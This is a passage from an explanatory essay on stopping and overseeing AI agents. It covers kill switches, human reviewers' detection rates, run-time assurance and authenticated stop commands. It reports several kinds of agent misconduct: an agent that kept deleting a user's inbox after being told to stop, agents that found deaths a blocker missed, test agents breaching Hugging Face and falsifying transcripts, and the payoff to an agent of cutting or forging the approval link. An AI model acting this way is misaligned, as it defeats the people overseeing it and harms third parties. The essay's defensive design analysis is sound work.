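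A 2026 opinion article in Gulf News recommends checking unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting anything. A restarted agent may find an invoice that looks unpaid and pay it again. If every payment carries a unique reference number, the queue can reject the duplicate.

### What the British guidance asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on autonomous agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately". The NCSC adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, so emergency controls should also be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agent and the infrastructure that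 runs its model.

In the payments example, these controls would stop the purchasing agent but not the queued payment. They would stop the delegated payment only if the operator also applied them to the helper. Much of the guidance, however, concerns work that makes a fuller stop possible. Before deployment, an organisation should write down what an agent must never do and list everything it can reach, directly or indirectly, which here would include the queue and the helper.

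The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity. If an agent uses an employee's login instead, revoking the login locks out the employee too. Credentials should be as short-lived as possible. A proxy can add them to the agent's requests without showing them to the agent, which also gives the operator a single place to withdraw access.

The guidance recommends blocking every network connection that the task doesn't need. It describes four levels of restriction, from unlimited access to no external network, with the model running locally. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, run the agent separately from the service that runs the model. An operator can then cut the link between them without switching off a model that other people are using.

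Turner reports that the NCSC recommends using several layers of these barriers and regularly checking their configuration, because agents may discover weaknesses in any of them. The NCSC also warns against relying on the prompt alone. An agent on a long task may lose an important instruction when its harness shortens the conversation to save space, whereas a firewall rule stays in force.

An organisation must also decide who may use these controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier advice that organisations should decide who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it before they deploy it. The organisation must also replace "immediately" with a deadline in seconds.

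### Broad and narrow stops

Holding the company's account catches the queued and delegated payments, but it also delays everyone else's. Suppose the account sends 400 payments an hour and each delay costs €5. A 30-minute hold then costs €1,000. Revoking only the helper's credential costs almost nothing, but there is some probability m that the operator finds the helper too late. If the company can't recover the money, the broad stop is cheaper when

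m × €9,000 > €1,000,

which means when m is above about 11%. With a good log of delegations, m might be 2%, and the narrow stop would be better. The operator can also combine the two by holding the account for five minutes while tracing the agent's work, then releasing everything unrelated. At the same rate, that costs about €170.

False stops can cost more than the monitor saves. The monitor described earlier wrongly halted an agent about 180 times for every necessary stop. If each halt meant an account hold costing €1,000, the false stops would cost about €180,000 for every €9,000 loss prevented. An automatic monitor should therefore trigger only a narrow, easily reversed action, such as holding a single payment, and a person should decide whether to hold the account.

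The more services depend on the same model, the more harm a broad stop does. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a model's sudden removal could disrupt work overnight. IT Brew reports advice to divide agents into small local groups and give each agent's work a separate identity, so that the operator can cut off one agent without the others. The operator has to do this before an emergency, because if twenty agents share a password, nobody can revoke access for just one of them.

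The security company Check Point warns in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that users may also try to get around controls that interrupt work too readily. It recommends blocking the dangerous action and offering the agent a safe alternative. In laboratory tests by Check Point, which sells security products, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no protection. An acceptable alternative also reduces what an agent can gain in training by defeating the veto.

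### Teaching a network to veto

To veto every dangerous action, a person must watch every action the agent takes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn this job from a person. They trained agents on three Atari games and defined one catastrophe in each. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

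One researcher watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The team then trained a second network, the "blocker", to imitate these decisions, and the blocker took over at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set it to err on the side of blocking, since a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm.

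Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen first by a human and then by the blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had never seen, including one that the team had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

Agents trained with penalties but without blocking caused far fewer catastrophes, but they never stopped completely. Even an agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker attempted the catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. Saunders and colleagues found that the attempts became rarer only when they switched off learning, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger. A blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

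Road Runner was harder because an agent could score more by dying on the first level and replaying part of it than by playing the difficult second level. The blocker initially kept deaths low, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way of dying that the blocker didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still one every 10,000 frames. The rate without oversight was 0.005, fifty times higher. The agent never tampered with the blocker, which was outside it, but training rewarded the agent for finding ways of dying that the blocker missed.

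Saunders and colleagues also calculated the human labour needed to train a blocker:

time = seconds per judgement × frames per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a person about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one catastrophe every 166 frames. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. Training a blocker on an agent that already behaves well is therefore slow, and the researchers suggest deliberately seeking out catastrophes to speed it up. They chose catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment. If the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames earlier, the person has to foresee the harm, which takes much more skill.

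*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) proposes a supervisor that decides whether to block an action based on how the agent reached its current situation, so the agent can keep learning the value of actions that are sometimes blocked. For example, a robot with a faulty motor drive may be more likely to break down if it turns right twice in a row. The supervisor forbids a right turn only if the last move was also a right turn, so the robot can still try that turn when it arrives another way. It can then learn the same policy as an unrestricted robot. Some rules make this impossible, such as one that lets a robot on a four-by-four grid move right only after two moves up, because the robot can then never move right from the bottom two rows. Chen gives an exact condition for telling in advance whether a rule still lets the agent learn the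 unrestricted policy, but checking it requires a known world in which every action has a predictable result.

### Run-time assurance

The Road Runner blocker failed because it had to recognise danger from examples. Where engineers can calculate danger, they can instead use run-time assurance, which combines a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple backup controller that they can verify. A monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out, and allows it only if the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

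The vehicle moves at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to brake. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. With another 0.3 metres for sensor error, the backup must brake when an obstacle is 2.5 metres away. If the vehicle starts at a safe distance and the monitor never allows a command that would make braking too late, the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof covers the monitor, the sensors and the brakes, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network.

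The backup depends on correct figures. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the vehicle needs four metres to stop and the backup starts braking too late. A learned controller that gained reward by driving close to obstacles could also make such errors more likely to matter.

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots would not tolerate frequent interruptions to ordinary low flying. The calculation of when to pull up would be the same if a learned policy were flying, but the system takes over from a human, who may have lost consciousness, so its record doesn't show how well such a system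 would contain a policy that had adapted to it.

Office agents are harder to protect in this way, because no calculation shows whether an email or a refund is safe. A designer can still verify simple limits. For example, a payment system could hold any payment that would take an agent's spending for the day above €20,000. This would cap the damage even if the operator was asleep. But it would let through all three payments in the earlier example, which total €19,000.

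## The operator who has to notice, decide and act

A program can enforce a spending limit, but a person has to judge whether the company owes the money. The reliability calculation assumed an operator who notices 90% of problems and decides to stop 95% of those she notices. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents did considerably worse, and in one experiment they caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

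### Where a stop gets lost

An operator can't notice an action the system doesn't show her. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace they had been given. The agents crossed no permission boundary, so a system that asks for consent only at the boundary would not have prompted the participants.

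If a request does appear, she still has to understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Some reports fall into both groups. These reports illustrate how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does because they leave out the occasions when it worked.

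An operator who understands the request may still consent because she trusts the agent, has a deadline, or doesn't want to hold up the work. If she says no, she may be too late, or the agent may carry on anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

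After a refusal, agents typically look for another way to finish the task, so the operator may also face the same harmful action in a different form. Suppose she refuses a harmful action 80% of the time, and the agent proposes it in three different forms that she judges independently. She blocks all three with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If she refuses it only 40% of the time, the probability is about 6%. One defence is to count refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which an automatic classifier, rather than the user, reviews the coding agent's actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

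### Bias, complacency and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system over contrary evidence. An operator with this bias sees that a supplier's bank account has changed but believes the agent, which has marked the payment as verified. A complacent operator doesn't look at the account number because the last 500 payments were fine. Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after a lot of clicking.

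Fatigue, complacency and automation bias all lead to mistaken approvals, but they need different remedies. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue but won't cure complacency, which a more reliable agent may even make worse. To counter automation bias, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent and some reason to give it weight.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work, and that this decline can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it. Attackers can also cause the decline deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

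### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew members, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports. The system had classified one as a missile homing on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

In its official inquiry, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found a chain of failures but often had too little data to establish exact causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had been trained to trust the software.

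This design suits a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has no time to debate each target. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amount to about one per 20,000 flights, so almost no operator could have learned from experience to distrust the system. Yet they were two of only eleven engagements, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports and calls unacceptable. An operator deciding whether to veto a launch needs to know how often the system is wrong when it reports a missile, and that can be nearly one time in five even if the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

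The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. More control alone would have helped little, because a crew member with seconds to decide, a wrong label on the screen and no other source of information has no good reason to use their veto.

### A thousand requests

Harmful requests from office agents are presumably rare too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. The operator catches 80% of these and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. She stops 4 harmful actions, misses 1, and refuses about 20 harmless ones (0.02 × 995). About five in six of her refusals are therefore mistakes, even though she judges most requests correctly.

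If fatigue cuts the operator's detection rate to 40%, she stops 2 of the 5 requests she should refuse and still wrongly refuses about 20 others. Her manager would hardly see a difference, because she approved 976 requests when she was alert and approves 978 now.

Suppose instead that a filter automatically approves 900 harmless requests and sends her the other 100, including all 5 harmful ones. If her detection rate returns to 80%, she again stops 4 harmful requests, but makes only about 2 false refusals. In the last row of the table, the filter wrongly approves one of the harmful requests.

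| Requests she sees | Harmful ones among them | Detection rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Even an imperfect filter can make the whole system safer. If having fewer requests to review raises the operator's detection rate from 40% to 80%, she stops more harmful requests than before as long as the filter forwards more than half of them. If her rate was already 80% and stays there, the harmful requests the filter misses reduce the number she stops. At 20 seconds per decision, a filter that cuts 1,000 requests to 100 also cuts her review time from more than five and a half hours to 33 minutes.

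### What people caught in experiments

For its own test of permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew to be a coding study. They didn't know which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.)

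The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. At the testers' overall rate, an operator would stop fewer than one of the 5 harmful requests in 1,000.

Anthropic sells the alternative that did so well. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in the test environment could do harm. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. To judge the 89%, a buyer also needs to know how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which Anthropic doesn't report.

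Yan got a rather different result in a study of 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. In another, a model reviewed the actions. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

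The group that made rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the overreach, although such rules should protect people from their own tired decisions. That was 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the model (3 to 26), mostly because of the rules people chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. By then people tended to say yes, and users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

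Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and had practised on examples. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people who rarely meet a problem may stop looking for it. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed, but an operator's ordinary day is probably more like the Anthropic testers' session.

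### What the usage figures leave open

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can tell very little from that rate about how carefully users review requests unless we also know how many requests were harmful and which ones users refused. The alert operator in the example approved 97.6% of requests while stopping four of the five harmful ones. An operator who refused 3% of requests at random would have almost the same approval rate but would usually stop none of the harmful ones.

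Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which Claude Code also submits for approval and which users reject 39% of the time. So users of the same product do scrutinize its requests when they care about the decision. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

People also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users who have run about 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with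 5% for new users.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often because they have turned off the approval prompts, not because they are more vigilant. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but without prompts they have to interrupt it. Perhaps many experienced users have exchanged routine approval for active supervision, but a higher interruption rate isn't enough to show this, and some interruptions may just add a forgotten detail. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, so their habits don't show how a typical new user will change.

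The company's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to what they wanted from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The approval counts can't distinguish between these motives. They also don't show where the agent was working, which matters because approving everything is sensible in a sealed test environment.

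### The breach that nobody saw

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do. It believed the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another, so nobody was waiting to approve or refuse what they did there. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

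| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to unexpected activity by test agents. On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that an internal service has been compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
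| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face, tells the company and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

OpenAI found the link between the agents and the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An operator with a perfect stop button would not have pressed it during the attack, because she would not have known the attack was happening.

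There was too much for one person to read anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them all. METR's investigators already knew what had happened and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale, so even someone who read everything might have been misled.

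The failures were in understanding and deciding as well as in noticing. The staff who responded on 27 June noticed something and traced it to the right test, but they didn't understand where it was leading and decided to let it run. In late May, another team had seen agents communicating without authorisation, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the significance of this in early July. People inside the company had the information, but none of them both understood it and was ready to stop the tests.

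Looking back, OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A warning is only useful if the person who gets it decides to act, and on 27 June an earlier warning did not lead to a stop.

### Could an agent talk its operator out of stopping it?

An agent that can hold a conversation can argue with its operator. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and other universities, measured how well AI systems argue with strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports their four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI system, and rated it again.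 Most chats lasted about 15 minutes.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than a conversation about a different topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by about 8 points, and professional canvassers by about 7. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

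The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, that number fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

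An operator's situation differs from that of the study's participants, mostly in her favour. The participants were paid volunteers who had signed up for a chat, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI system. An operator knows she is dealing with an agent, can check its claims against a bank statement, and can end the conversation at any time. Her question is also more concrete than a political one. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, and none of the systems was trying to avoid being stopped, so the study measured their ability to persuade but not how often an agent would use that ability against its operator.

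Other differences from the study could leave an operator more exposed. An operator who needs the agent to explain its own work may have no independent record, such as a bank statement, to check. The effects on opinion faded from about 13 points to about 2 over five to ten months, but that doesn't help if the operator has already approved an irreversible payment. Nobody appears to have established how often an agent can talk a trained operator out of a justified stop, and I would not assume from this study that the rate is either high or negligible. It would be sensible for the harness to show the operator the amount, recipient and effect of an action, and to keep the agent's argument short, although the limited systems in the experiment still moved people by about 10 points.

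An agent can also persuade without making an argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident, denser or easier to skim as its user tires. Such a change could mean that the agent is adapting to weaker oversight or encouraging it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Rationing requests has the most support, though much of it is indirect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer 5 actions a day with one that sends 500, and shows how the second can be less safe. Its results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from tests on people. The decline among Anthropic's testers also supports rationing. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts let more overreach through, so cutting the number alone could weaken oversight. Which requests the operator sees matters at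 least as much as how many. She might review the agent's plan once, then only the steps she can't undo.

Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether the operator is paying attention. The employer occasionally inserts a harmful request that has no effect if approved, and counts how many she refuses. Without such tests, nobody counts the harmful requests she misses. An accurate estimate takes many tests. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. After 80 out of 100, the range is still 71% to 87%. The planted requests must look like real ones, or she will learn to recognise them. Regular tests might also keep her alert by making bad requests less rare, though her detection rate may then fall when the tests stop.

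A second operator helps less if both operators tend to miss the same requests. If two people each catch 40% of harmful requests, judge independently, and can each refuse a request, together they catch 64%, though false refusals also rise from about 20 to 39 per 1,000 requests. Anthropic's figures suggest that independence is hard to get. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Adding a human to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Two people might do better than a person paired with a machine, but two operators who read the same summary will probably miss the same things. The second operator needs different information, such as the supplier's original invoice.

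The evidence for training is thinner. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that operators regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks. These are plausible recommendations rather than measured effects. The Patriot case at least shows that the content of training matters, since those crews had learned to trust the software. A reasonable response would be to include training cases where the system is confidently wrong.

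Authority to stop without penalty is also untested on operators of AI agents, but the arithmetic strongly supports it. Five in six refusals by a good operator are mistakes. If her employer counts each one against her, she can improve her record by approving everything, and on most days nothing bad will follow. The employer should judge a refusal by what she knew at the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

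Since then, OpenAI has begun to expect the responsible teams to pause an activity if its monitoring pages them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, "not required" would not have been enough to keep the run going on 27 June. The company aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

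## When commands are lost, jammed or forged

An operator can notice a problem and decide in time but still fail to reach the agent. Her command may pass through a console, a server, a radio and a relay before it takes effect. Any of these can break down, and anyone who controls one of them can interfere with the command. Every override therefore needs a rule for what happens when no command arrives. For example, OpenAI's planned rule ends a test if nobody answers the page.

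### How a command goes wrong on the way

| Failure | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A refusal spends 15 seconds in a server's queue | Priority for stops, expiry times on consent |
| Accidental loss | A drone flies behind a hill | Repeated sending, a second route |
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns the operator's signal in noise | A cable or a distant frequency, a safe default on silence |
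| Blocking | Someone who controls a relay discards refusals and forwards everything else | A second route, sequence numbers that reveal the gap |
| Forgery | A stranger sends a command in the owner's name | Authentication |
| Replay | Yesterday's genuine "approved" arrives again today | Sequence numbers, expiry times |

These defences can't replace one another, because authentication can't recover a lost message and a forger can also send commands over a spare radio.

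Delay can do as much damage as loss. In the earlier time budget, a stop took effect after 20 seconds, during which the agent completed ten actions. If the command waits another 15 seconds in a queue, the agent completes about 18. The simplest remedy for accidental loss is to send the command more than once. If the link loses 10% of messages independently, all three copies of a command will be lost once in 1,000 attempts on average.

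### Checking that a command is genuine

The operator's console authenticates a command by adding a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the receiver checks the code before acting. If console and receiver share one key, anyone who copies it from the receiver can forge commands. Digital signatures avoid this because the console signs with a private key and the receiver holds only a public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. An agent that found the public key could not use it to approve its own requests. It could still switch off the check if it controlled the machine that performs it, so the check should run on a machine where the agent has no account.

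A signature proves who sent a command but not when. Suppose the operator signs command number 45, which approves the queued payment of €6,000 to the named supplier in the earlier example and is valid until 10:05. Changing the amount to €60,000 invalidates the signature. If someone sends the same message again at 10:03, the gate rejects it because it has already accepted number 45 and now takes only higher numbers. If a server holds the message until 10:20, the gate rejects it because it has expired.

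The gate must keep its count through a restart, or old approvals may start working again. Expiry times need a clock that an attacker can't set back. If the operator is online, the gate can instead send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a signed answer that contains it.

An approval should expire quickly because the facts behind it may change, but a stop should stay in force until the operator signs a release. Otherwise an agent could wait for the stop to expire. The gate must also refuse approval number 45 if it arrives after stop number 46, because the operator changed her mind after sending the approval.

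It's harder to decide what to do with a stop command that has no valid signature. The stop button beside an escalator doesn't require a login, because a false stop causes only a few minutes' delay and the person has to be present to cause one. An agent on the internet can receive messages from anyone, and one agent shut itself down for a stranger who was using its owner's display name. One compromise is to let an unsigned stop pause the agent for a minute while the system checks with the operator, with a limit on how often this can happen. Testers can measure how often a language model obeys a forged stop, but a gateway that checks signatures doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

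Authentication also makes some genuine stop commands fail. If the link delivers 99% of commands but the receiver wrongly rejects one in 50 of those, because a certificate has expired or the operator has mislaid her security key, only about 97% get through and the failure rate roughly triples. A designer who adds authentication should therefore include these rejections in the override's failure rate and give the operator a second key.

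### What silence is worth to the agent

The default on silence also affects what an agent can learn from reward. Take the agent that earns 1 for a completed task and nothing for a vetoed one. If the operator vetoes a share v of tasks, a working link is worth 1 − v to the agent. If D is its expected reward when the link fails, the agent's gain from losing the link is

D − (1 − v).

With v = 0.3, a working link is worth 0.7. Under "proceed", the agent completes every task during an outage, so D is 1 and it gains 0.3 compared with a working link. Under "halt", D is 0 and it loses 0.7. The other rows of the table use illustrative figures.

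| Default on silence | Expected reward without the link | Gain from losing the link |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | +0.3 |
| Hold, then proceed (lateness costs 0.05) | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| Hand over to a deputy who vetoes 10% | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Hold until the link returns (80% return in time) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Return to base and abandon the task | 0 | −0.7 |
| Halt | 0 | −0.7 |

A hold can have positive or negative value to the agent, depending on how it ends. A workflow that approves a request after ten minutes without an answer leaves most of the incentive in place, even though it looks cautious. Handing over to a deputy avoids the incentive only if the deputy is at least as strict as the operator. Returning and halting are worth the same to this agent, so the choice between them depends on which leaves the machine in a safer state.

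Under "halt", unlike in Hamilton's story, an agent gains nothing by cutting the link, even if it can predict the operator's answer. A task she would refuse is worth 0 with or without the link.

Under "halt", an agent can still gain by forging approval, because that lets it complete a vetoed task. If it could forge approval every time, its expected reward would rise from 0.7 to 1, the same gain of 0.3 it would get from cutting the link under "proceed". A safe default therefore makes it more important to protect the signing key. The agent may also avoid useful work where the link is unreliable. For example, if the link fails half the time in a basement, a task there has an expected reward of only 0.35, and training could teach the agent to prefer tasks upstairs. As with interruptions, whether training teaches any of this depends on the learning rule and on what the software records when the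 link fails.

A designer could make this agent indifferent to the link by letting a random 70% of tasks through during an outage, so that D equals 0.7. But the system would then also carry out 70% of the tasks the operator would have vetoed, so removing the incentive is not enough to make a default safe.

### What a safe default costs

If agents halt by default when they lose the operator's signal, they have no reason to attack the link, but anyone who wants to stop the system does. A jamming transmitter outside a warehouse could stop every radio-controlled robot inside. If the default were to proceed, the same transmitter would leave the robots running and block the operator's commands.

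When an agent can't get approval, the right default can depend on whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Suppose an agent pays unrecoverable refunds of €300, and holding one until the approval server comes back costs €5. If the operator would refuse 1% of refunds, paying without her approval costs €3 on average, so paying is cheaper. Holding becomes cheaper once she would refuse more than one in 60. Now suppose a fraudster disables the server to get false refunds through, and 10% of the requests are bad. Paying without approval then costs €30 per refund on average, so holding is cheaper. The agent sees the same outage in both cases, so it can't choose the right default from the outage alone. A sensible compromise is a spending cap, under which the agent pays refunds up to a fixed total during an outage and holds the rest.

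Some machines cannot safely stop where they are. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. A small multirotor drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the accident its operator wanted to prevent. For these machines the default has to be a manoeuvre, which needs working sensors and enough fuel or charge.

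### A heartbeat, worked through

Silence can mean that the link has failed or that the operator has no reason to intervene. To distinguish the two, the console sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If too many heartbeats are missing, the agent switches to its default.

Suppose the console sends one signal a second and the link loses each with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others. If the agent halts after k misses in a row, the average time until a false stop is

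(1 − pᵏ) ÷ [(1 − p) × pᵏ] seconds.

For k = 3 this is 0.999 ÷ 0.0009 = 1,110 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

| Misses before halting | Average time to a false stop | Longest wait after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 3 hours | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 31 hours | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 13 days | 6 seconds |

Each additional missed heartbeat required before the agent stops makes false stops about ten times rarer and adds a second of delay. An agent that acts every two seconds can complete two actions in three seconds and three in six, so waiting for six misses instead of three seems worthwhile here. Similarly, systems on MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use, typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the link as lost after four or five misses.

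The operator can also stop the agent by ceasing to send the heartbeat, just as a train driver stops a train by releasing the dead man's handle. No failure of the link can then prevent the stop, because a lost signal has the same effect as a deliberate stop. An attacker would have to forge heartbeats to keep the agent running, and authentication makes that difficult.

A heartbeat that the console sends automatically proves only that the console is on. The operator may be asleep in front of it. If the default is also meant to cover her absence, she has to do something at intervals to keep the signal going. That action should take some attention, or she will soon do it without looking at the screen.

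An ordinary heartbeat does not reveal selective blocking, because an attacker who controls a relay can forward the heartbeats and discard the refusals. The link then appears healthy although the veto no longer works. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number of the operator's latest command. If the signed heartbeat gives 46 and the gate has received nothing after 45, the gate can detect that a command is missing and apply the default.

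### Why jamming breaks the calculation

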